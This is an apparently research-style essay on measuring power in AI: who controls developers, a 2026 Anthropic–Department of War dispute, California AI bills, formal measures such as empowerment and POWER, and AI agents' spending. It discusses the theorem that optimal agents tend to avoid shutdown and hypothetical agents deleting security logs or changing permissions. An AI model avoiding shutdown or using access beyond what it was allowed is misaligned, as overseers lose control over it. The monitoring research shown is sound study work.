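| Who can veto a decision? | The Foundation's safety committee, on safety | The founders, on general shareholder matters | Musk, on shareholder matters |
| Who can stop the compute? | Microsoft and other suppliers | Amazon, Google and SpaceX | SpaceX |
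| Who can change the model? | OpenAI's managers and staff | Anthropic's managers and staff | xAI's managers and staff |

The charter is a better source on board appointments than the list of shareholders. The record should include vacant seats, the rules for tied votes, and who can remove the people making the appointments. It should also note any members shared by the appointing body and the board it is supposed to supervise, as at OpenAI.

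Funding gives an investor leverage only if the developer can't easily replace the money. OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 weakened Microsoft's leverage because others, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, also took part. A developer that needs new money every few months and can get it from only one investor is much less independent than it looks from its charter.

Vetoes are easy to find in documents but hard to evaluate, because people usually drop a proposal that they expect someone to block. The abandoned collaboration in 2023 may be an example. An unused veto could therefore be very effective or irrelevant. The best evidence that a veto matters is a plan that changed after the developer consulted the veto holder, but this usually comes out only in lawsuits and investigations.

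For rented compute, the main things to check are the notice period and the cost of moving. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. That is at most about 3.5% of the cash and credit Anthropic had in September 2026, so finding enough available chips within 90 days would probably be harder than paying for the move.

The people who can change a model are those who have its trained parameters, the computers to retrain it and permission to release the result. Trustees and shareholders normally have none of these. According to loops, Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so that the trust's directors have a chance to stop it. An observer could look for similar rules about retraining, and for records of who approved each major change.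 If the same few people can both change a model and approve the change, they have considerable control over it in practice, regardless of who elects the board.

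## Who prevails when developers and governments disagree

The fight over Sam Altman's dismissal revealed more about power at OpenAI than the company's charter did. Researchers can also use disputes to study relations between developers and governments, by listing the decisions on which the two sides disagreed and recording what each side wanted and who got it.

### Counting wins

Dahl used this method in *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Connecticut. He used interviews and documents to reconstruct the main decisions in three areas of local politics, which were urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He then noted who had proposed the policies the city adopted, who had blocked other people's proposals and who had tried and failed. The leaders differed from one area to the next, and hardly anyone except the mayors succeeded in more than one. Earlier researchers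 had asked well-informed residents to name the powerful people in their city, which measures reputation for power.

Political scientists who study lobbying call a later version of the method "preference attainment". They place each lobbyist's stated position and the final law on a scale, say from 0 (the strictest rules anyone proposed) to 100 (no rules at all). If *p* is the lobbyist's position, *s* the first draft and *o* the final law, then

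attainment = 100 − |p − o|

shift = |p − s| − |p − o|

If a bill starts at 20 and ends at 50, a developer that wanted 60 has an attainment of 90 and a shift of 30, because the bill moved 30 points closer to its position. If another bill starts and ends at 50, a developer that wanted 50 has an attainment of 100 but a shift of zero. Its scores would be the same whether it fought off every attempt to change the draft or did nothing.

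In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the largest American study of this kind, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for up to four years. Policy did not change at all on most of them, so defenders of the existing rules usually won. The better-funded side had only a slight advantage, partly because rich and poor groups often lobbied together.

### Anthropic against the Department of War

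The best-documented dispute between an AI developer and a government began in autumn 2025, when the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". This account of the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's terms already allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. The limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical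 means of stopping uses that broke them.

Anthropic and the US Defense Department each had something the other wanted. Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million, and its model had initially been the only one available on classified networks, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the company's right to refuse and made its case in an essay, an interview and a public letter. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

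On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and the Department's partners, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Quartz (2026) reports that the government had never before used the supply-chain label against an American company.

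Agencies began to comply that day. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and within a week the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs had withdrawn or suspended it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

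It sued in two courts, because the Department had relied on two statutes.

| Date (2026) | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Suspends all the measures | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all claims | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

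In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She noted that an under secretary had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the Department formally designated the company a risk. She left the Department free to choose another supplier.

The majority in Washington held that the Department had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own limits is not a supply chain risk under the statute. The California ruling in Anthropic's favour, made under a different statute, remained in effect. The Washington case was still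 open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Scoring the dispute

Dahl's method turns the dispute into a short list of contested decisions.

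| Proposal by the government | Anthropic's position | Ahead in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its last two limits | Against | Anthropic |
| The Department labels Anthropic a risk and excludes Claude from its sensitive systems | Against the label | Department, unless the full court reverses |
| Military contractors end all business with Anthropic | Against | Anthropic |
| All federal agencies stop using Claude | Against | Anthropic |

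Anthropic leads 3–1, but its last two wins come from the same judgment. If they are counted as one decision, the tally is 2–1. Dahl's method of tallying wins has no rule for how finely to divide a dispute or how much weight to give each part.

The count also omits what the Department wanted most, advanced AI whose use no supplier could veto, which it got from other companies. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that by 1 May the Department had agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had not tried to prevent this, so the agreements do not count as a defeat for it. But they show that the Department depended on Anthropic much less than the company's early monopoly on classified networks suggested.

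Rivals' behaviour was more mixed than their contracts suggest. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software. OpenAI also lists red lines, much like Anthropic's, against mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If its software can block such uses, OpenAI may have more practical control over the military's use of its models than Anthropic had under stricter terms, but outsiders can't check whether the software can do this. The Decoder notes that it is unclear why the Department accepted these limits from OpenAI. It also reports that a public backlash against the deal pushed Claude's app past ChatGPT to first place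 in Apple's App Store.

In Dahl's terms, the threats seem to have had almost no effect on whether Anthropic would give up its two limits, since it refused both before and after them. The government had considerable power to hurt the company, but courts kept it from using most of that power. Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 suggests that the dispute did little lasting commercial damage, although customers might have behaved differently without the March injunction. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Department's terms, but it could not decide how the American military uses AI. Much of what it won depended on judges, and a company facing the same threats in a country without independent courts would probably have done worse.

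Congress may change the rules for future disputes. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defence bill that would stop the Department of War from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

### A Californian bill, line by line

The method works better on legislation than on a single dispute, because developers publish letters asking for specific changes to bills. For example, in July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, if legislators amended it. The table compares four of Anthropic's main requests with the text that the legislature passed in August.

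| Anthropic's request | Text passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharply limit penalties before any harm occurs | Penalties only after serious harm or when a threat is imminent | Mostly granted |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | No division, though a smaller board remained | Mostly granted |
| Let courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Included | Granted |
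| Drop the duty of cloud companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of compute | Kept | Refused |

Three out of four is a high score, and there is direct evidence that Anthropic's letter influenced the bill. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, said he had accepted a number of the company's proposals. But other critics had asked for some of the same changes, so they can't all be attributed to Anthropic alone. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

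OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The veto left California's rules unchanged, so the bill's opponents won completely if success is measured by the resulting law, although Anthropic did best if it is measured by the bill's text.

That victory lasted exactly a year. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and the law includes a much narrower version, covering incident reports. A score would have ranked OpenAI above Anthropic in 2024 and below it in 2025. Scores for a single bill are therefore weak evidence of lasting power, and researchers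 need to follow an issue for several years, as Baumgartner and his colleagues did.

### A leaked draft and the price of access

Public letters may not show what a company wants, because lobbyists can ask for more than they expect to get or support in public what they try to weaken in private. Leaked documents can help check a company's public position. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require organisations that evaluate models to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

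Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and quickly promised to rewrite it, which suggests that critics had some influence over the company too. The draft is fairly close to Anthropic's 2024 letter, since both would limit the government's strongest powers to imminent dangers. It is evidence of what Anthropic wants, but nobody can judge whether Anthropic prevailed until Congress adopts or rejects something.

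Spending is easier to count. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. More money goes to campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums predate most of the 2026 campaign, so they understate what the two sides had by the November elections.

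Political spending is an input to power, like chips, so a developer that spends more doesn't necessarily have more power. Two campaigns that spend equal amounts against each other may cancel out, and a company may spend heavily because it is losing. Anthropic's $3 million of lobbying was less than 0.1% of its revenue in 2025, so it could easily have paid for more if it had thought more would help. To connect spending with power, a researcher would have to compare similar decisions made with and without the spending, and there are few such cases in the AI industry so far.

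### What a list of disputes leaves out

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to Dahl's approach within a year of his book, arguing in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful people also keep questions that threaten them off the agenda and let only safe ones come to a decision. A researcher who counts votes and vetoes would find open competition and miss the questions that never came up. A provision in the leaked bill would keep a question off the agenda of 50 state legislatures at once by overriding state laws.

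Dahl's defenders replied that nobody can observe a decision that did not happen. Matthew Crenson addressed this problem in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing similar places. East Chicago, Indiana, adopted air pollution controls in 1949, while neighbouring Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. Researchers could similarly compare AI laws across states and countries, or compare successive drafts of a law. For example, an early version of SB 53 required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Someone who scored only the last round of debate would miss the dispute over audits.

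Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the most effective power shapes people's wishes so that they never object. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because a developer's models answer questions from hundreds of millions of people, possibly including questions about how to regulate that developer. The usual reply to Lukes is that his theory requires an outsider to know what people would want if nobody had influenced them. Experiments can answer the smaller question of whether a model changes what its users want, without determining what they ought to want. Researchers could randomly assign people to use different models for some months and then compare their opinions on AI policy.

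Brian Barry's objection concerns the wins themselves. In *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980) he pointed out that people often get what they want without having done anything to bring it about. He split success into two parts:

success = luck + decisiveness

Luck is the probability that an actor gets its way without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying adds. Suppose Newsom would have vetoed SB 1047 with probability 0.7 if OpenAI had said nothing, and 0.8 once it objected. OpenAI's success is 0.8, but only 0.1 of that is decisiveness, which is what Dahl's formula measures. (The probabilities are invented.)

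The political scientist Keith Dowding later added that some actors are *systematically* lucky. Officials who want jobs and tax revenue tend to favour what large employers favour, whether or not the employers lobby. This luck matters as much as power for predicting the next law, but the company can depend on it less because it can disappear when officials' interests change.

Governments may also give way before a dispute begins. Crenson found that U.S. Steel hardly needed to act in Gary, because its reputation was enough to discourage officials from raising the issue of air pollution. A large campaign fund could work similarly, if legislators drop a proposal before the fund has spent anything against them. If every government feared a developer enough to avoid disputes with it, the developer would have no disputes on its record, and the method would give it no score.

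Companies can give way to governments too. After the measures against Anthropic, Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management quoted by Northeastern University (2026), said that contract terms "may become less negotiable". Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Some of the eight companies that accepted lawful use may have agreed out of that fear, but others may never have minded the terms. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had not raised its concerns. The contracts look the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require internal emails or early drafts, which usually become public only when a company refuses and the matter reaches a court.

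## Mathematical measures of an AI agent's power

Researchers measure an AI agent's power by looking at what its surroundings allow it to do. They can't measure it as they would a company's, because an agent working inside an office network has no shareholders, no market share, and no record of bills it opposed or lawsuits it won.

Mathematical measures of an agent's power represent its surroundings as a set of *states*, each a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "logged out, with $500 in the account". In every state the agent chooses an *action*, which leads to a new state, either for certain or with some probability. If the model also attaches a reward to each state, it is a Markov decision process, the standard model in research on learning by trial and error. An agent has more power in a state from which it can do more, but researchers disagree about what counts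 as "more".

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment* in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about a later state:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the later state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions in state s.

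If the agent's actions lead reliably to *k* different states, its empowerment is log₂ *k*, so four reachable states give 2 bits and eight give 3. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each produces its own result 90% of the time and the other button's result 10% of the time. The agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked. If each button produced either result half the time, the agent's empowerment would be zero.

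Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013) that empowerment measures only an agent's potential influence. An agent that could open any of eight doors has 3 bits of empowerment even if it never moves, which fits Weber's idea that an actor can hold power without using it.

The original definition of empowerment counts an effect only if the agent's own sensors can detect it. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. This is a flaw for safety purposes, because an agent that emails instructions to a stranger may never find out what the stranger did. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a version in which a chosen "sensor" picks out the parts of the state that count. An evaluator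 could choose a sensor that includes effects the agent can't see.

Empowerment is also "notoriously expensive to compute", according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021). An agent that can choose among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible action sequences.

### POWER and the theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state a number. V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, with rewards shrinking by a factor γ for each step of delay. Their measure, written in capitals, is

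POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so it can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, which gives it 2/3 on average. With *k* states to choose from, the average is *k*/(*k* + 1).

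| States the agent can settle in | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |

POWER levels off here because no reward can exceed 1. It also depends on which goals the average includes. If the only goal were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER.

To get a result that holds for any goal, Turner and colleagues considered every way of shuffling a goal's rewards among the states. Their main theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, a larger set D and a smaller set D′. An outcome here is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. The theorem holds under these conditions:

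- The environment has a finite number of states and actions.
- The agent acts optimally and cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future.
- Swapping some states with others turns D′ into a part of D.
- Any other long-run outcomes worth choosing share no states with D or D′.

For any goal, at least as many shuffles then favour ending up in D as favour ending up in D′. Shutdown is usually a single outcome, while staying active leaves many others open, so optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. If there are four final states, one of which is shutdown, and their rewards all differ, the highest reward lands on shutdown in a quarter of the shuffles. Turner and Tadepalli proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of shuffles in a small example from the earlier paper.

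The theorem is weaker evidence about real AI systems than the paper's title suggests. It gives every shuffle equal weight, but developers don't pick goals at random. Real models don't act optimally and rarely see the whole state of their environment, although Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over. They also found an environment in which most goals are better achieved without seeking POWER, and they left open when an agent that seeks POWER would take it from others. Behavioural tests are needed to find out whether actual systems seek power.

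### Counting the goals an agent can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that counts attainable goals. They revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They designed it for people, so that an AI system could aim to preserve human power, but the formula also works for an AI agent:

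power(s) = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The sum covers all possible goals *g*, and C(g) is the probability that the agent would attain *g* if it tried, reduced somewhat for delay. Ignoring delay, four goals that the agent can attain for certain give log₂(4 × 1) = 2 bits. Four goals that it can each attain with probability one half give log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. With a probability of one quarter each, the score is −2 bits. (The 2026 version normally also counts a goal that the present state already meets, which keeps the score from falling below zero. These examples leave that goal out.)

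In the middle example, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit if nothing happens when it fails, but only 0.21 bits if failure leads to one of the other three outcomes at random. The goal-counting score is zero in both cases because the agent gets what it wants half the time.

C(g) is calculated from a model of how the agent actually behaves, including its mistakes, while empowerment and POWER assume perfect choices. This matters when there are many options: Heitzig and Potham show that someone who chooses less accurately from longer menus loses power once the menu passes a certain length, whereas empowerment would always be higher for the longer menu.

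The form of the score follows from a few axioms. Renaming the goals must not change the score, unreachable goals must not affect it, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states must not affect which of them ranks higher. If the score must also rise smoothly with each probability, it has to depend on a sum with one term per goal. Delaying every goal equally must not change the ranking of states, so each term has to be a power of the probability. Moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise the score, so the exponent has to be greater than 1. The score for two unrelated situations must be the sum of their separate scores, which requires a logarithm. For example, an agent with four certain options in one situation and eight in another has 32 combinations of options and a total score of 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

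The axioms do not require the exponent to be exactly 2. Heitzig and Potham chose 2 partly because the scores for *k* separate outcomes then range symmetrically around zero, from −log₂ *k* to log₂ *k*.

The preference for reliability is the most debatable axiom. An agent that can attain either of two goals with 70% probability scores −0.03 bits. An agent that is certain to attain one of them and can never attain the other scores 0, even though it has no choice. People who think of power as having options would probably rank the first agent higher.

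The score can also include what Brian Barry called luck. If four goals will all come true whatever the agent does, the agent still scores 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version mostly avoids this by recommending a set of goals of which exactly one comes true in any course of events. An agent with no influence then can't score above zero. The 2026 version allows goals to overlap.

Heitzig and Potham tested the first version in a small grid with one robot and one person, who was behind a locked door. They rewarded the robot only for increasing the person's power, without telling it where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

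### Adding up power across people

Heitzig and Potham don't simply add people's scores together, because large gains for a few could then hide losses for everyone else. Their total is

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

where a larger ξ gives more weight to people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 3 bits each, for a total of 2 bits. If one rises to 10 bits and the other falls to 1, the simple sum grows from 6 to 11, but this total falls to about 1. A measure like this could therefore detect that power was becoming concentrated even while average power rose.

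Heitzig and Potham originally set ξ to 1 to protect each person's last bit of power, a choice between two options. With this setting, taking that bit from one person lowers the total even if one other person, who already has at least 1 bit, gains any amount of power. But large enough gains for two others can outweigh the loss. Under the formula in the 2026 paper, ξ must be about 20 to protect one person's last bit against gains by a million others who start with 1 bit each.

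The total also falls whenever the population grows. One person with 2 bits gives a total of 2, while two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. The total is therefore suitable for comparing different situations for the same people, but not countries or companies of different sizes.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) estimates empowerment from records of what agents did, because nobody can list all the states of an agent that browses websites and writes text. It defines *effective empowerment* as the information that the agent's actual choices carry about a later state. This measures only the influence an agent uses, so an agent that could open any of eight doors but always opened the same one would score zero.

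The method converts each observation and action from text into a list of numbers. Two neural networks then learn to pick out, from a batch of observations, the one that came later. They do this once with only the current observation and once with the agent's action as well. The estimate is based on how much knowing the action improves the prediction.

Song and colleagues first tried this on two text games in which they could calculate the true values. In one, the agent moved around a grid with boxes in it. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three rods. The estimates ranked states much as the true values did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement). Agents had more empowerment when they could move the boxes, and when the disks were spread across the rods instead of stacked on one.

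Changes to the agent also affected its estimated empowerment. Without instructions to reason step by step, it fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. But the estimates can be sensitive to wording. When another model rephrased the observations, the average in the Tower of Hanoi fell from 0.22 bits to 0.03, although the game had not changed.

The researchers then used WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The table gives the estimated empowerment of three OpenAI models and the share of tasks they completed.

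| Website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 0.42 bits, 11% | 0.51 bits, 14% | 0.38 bits, 12% |
| Reddit (forum) | 0.42 bits, 5% | 0.71 bits, 14% | 0.39 bits, 17% |
| Shopping | 0.50 bits, 16% | 0.69 bits, 13% | 0.55 bits, 15% |
| Shop administration | 0.36 bits, 9% | 0.46 bits, 15% | 0.36 bits, 17% |

When Song and colleagues include a fourth model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, they report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and performance on every site except Shopping, where they found no relationship. The correlation across all sites combined was only 0.39. Their performance score gives less credit for tasks that take more steps. On the forum, o3 completed the most tasks of the three OpenAI models but had the lowest empowerment. Empowerment therefore seems to track quick, effective navigation better than the ability to eventually complete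 a task.

The most useful result for monitoring came from a version of the shop administration site that required a login. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error.) The method found this difference without being given any information that logging in was important, which suggests that it could flag other moments when an agent gains access to something, although this was only one staged test with one model.

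High scores can also be false alarms. In 40% of its runs on the simulated forum, Qwen left the test site, often for the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment without helping it with its tasks. In a separate customer service test for a retailer, small models scored higher than a large one because they invented many kinds of invalid commands and got many different error messages. The models failed in almost all their attempts at the retail tasks. They did better on an airline's tasks, where empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 bits to 0.74. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that companies use now.

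### When the choice of goals reverses the ranking

The measures can disagree about which of two situations gives someone more power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either give this person a board of seven switches but block all the goals, or freeze the switches and make every goal attainable.

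With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals available, the person can reach one of four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher with the board, even though the board is useless for all four goals. The goal-counting score is 2 bits with the goals available and minus infinity with the board, because no goal is attainable.

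Changing the list of goals reverses the second ranking. If the goals were patterns of switches, the person could reach 64 patterns (6 bits) with the board but only the existing pattern (0 bits) without it. An evaluator has to decide which goals matter before calculating anything, because the right list can't be derived mathematically.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Besides empowerment, they calculated *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best state in 58% of environments. Goal revelation and a score based on attaining goals agreed in 42%. Random guesses would agree 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related, but none can replace another. The simulations made agreement more likely, because every outcome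 was a possible goal and there were no useless switches.

### An agent with a bank account or a company network

Researchers have mostly computed these measures in small or simulated environments. To apply them to an agent with real access, an evaluator would need:

- a description of the states, including balances, passwords, permissions and pending approvals;
- a list of the actions that the agent's tools allow, with any spending limits;
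- estimates of how people and other systems respond, such as how often a bank blocks a payment or a manager refuses a request;
- a time limit, since an agent can do more in a month than in an hour;
- a list of goals, for any measure that uses them.

Others' responses to an agent are probably the hardest part of measuring its power. Most of an agent's power in a company depends on what people let it do, and they may change their behaviour once they notice what it is doing. Other AI agents make this harder, because the standard formula for empowerment "does not extend directly to multiple interacting agents", as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment also misses indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions.

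The level of detail used to describe outcomes can also distort the result. Suppose an agent can make one payment of up to $1,000, in whole dollars, to any of 16 suppliers. Including the option of paying nobody, it has 16,001 possible outcomes, or 14.0 bits of empowerment. Counting in cents raises this to 20.6 bits, although it doesn't let the agent buy anything more of value. Adding a supplier that rents out servers raises the original figure by less than 0.1 bits, although it might let the agent run copies of itself.

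Goal-based scores avoid this problem only if the evaluator chooses the goals well. For example, an agent tested in a copy of a company's network might rent a server in 90% of attempts, hire a contractor in 80%, change another user's permissions in 10% and delete security logs in none, for a score of 0.55 bits. With an administrator's password, the last two rates rise to 80% and 70%, and the score rises by 0.82 to 1.37 bits. But if the evaluator had counted renting from each of ten server companies as a separate goal, the same password would have added only 0.17 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn about this kind of distortion and suggest treating every state as a goal, but the score would then depend on how finely the evaluator describes the states.

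For monitoring, changes in a score are more informative than its level, as long as the list of goals stays the same. A high score is not evidence of bad intentions, because an agent with an administrator's password has the same empowerment whether it would misuse the password or never use it.

Evaluators can also measure how much influence people keep when they work through an AI system. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a minimum value for goal revelation from two statistics in a system's logs. P is how often users get what they were trying to get, and K is the average number of goals that come true in a session, out of N possible ones:

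minimum = P log₂(P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

The formula compares users' success rate with the rate that chance would produce. Suppose there are 16 possible goals and two are met in an average session, so the chance rate is 12.5%. If users succeed 80% of the time, the minimum is 1.72 bits. If they succeed 40% of the time, the minimum is 0.34 bits. The formula also gives a positive number when users do worse than chance, so an evaluator has to check that they do better. The calculation requires knowing what users wanted in each session, which ordinary logs often don't record.

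## Money, permissions and decisions handed to AI systems

Companies and consumers now use AI agents every day. They give these agents money, computer access and decisions to make, and they ask them for advice. Researchers can already count some of this, but nobody has calculated a power score for the agents.

### Money an agent can spend alone

An agent's spending power is the amount it could spend before a person has to agree. An agent with a $5,000 limit therefore started with $5,000 of spending power, even if it has spent only $40. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 for American subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check, so by this standard the wallet gives agents no spending power. That may change, as Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*,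 reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), a plan by Visa and OpenAI would let users set spending caps and decide which purchases need approval.

Some businesses already give AI agents their own means of payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) describes cards that the financial company Mercury issues for agents, so that they no longer have to use an employee's card. If card companies published the combined limits on such cards, the total would directly measure agents' spending power.

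The best public data come from x402, a payment system that needs no human approval. The developer only has to put money in a program's wallet beforehand. When the program asks a website for something, such as live data, the site replies with a price, and the program signs a payment in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. An intermediary records the payment on a blockchain, which is a public ledger, and covers the fee. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics company Chainalysis, in which the cumulative number of payments on Base, the main blockchain for x402, rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million a little over a year later.

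That number is easy to inflate because facilitators cover the fees, so a developer can send the same money around its own wallets millions of times for almost nothing. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went. In 21% of payments, the money went back to the same wallet or circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% moved between linked wallets, and only 15% went to a recipient with no visible link to the payer. They calculated that the fees for all 136.7 million payments in their data totaled only about $356,000.

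Even a genuine purchase may not come from an AI agent, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) excludes wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, then applies two tests to the remaining payers. The loose test counts payers as agents if their payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also requires months of activity and either a public registration as an agent or purchases from more than one seller. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives another estimate, which excludes identified test payments and sham trades.

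| What the estimate includes | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All x402 payments on three blockchains, from May 2025 | Hodge | $52.7 million |
| All payments on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | Ling and colleagues | $44.1 million |
| Likely commerce on three blockchains | Hodge | $25.6 million |
| Payments on Base not provably circular | Ling and colleagues | $20.3 million |
| Payments without identified tests and sham trades, to April 2026 | Visa | $15.0 million |
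| Likely commerce by payers that behave like agents | Hodge | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |
| Payments on Base that reached a listed service | Ling and colleagues | $0.19 million |

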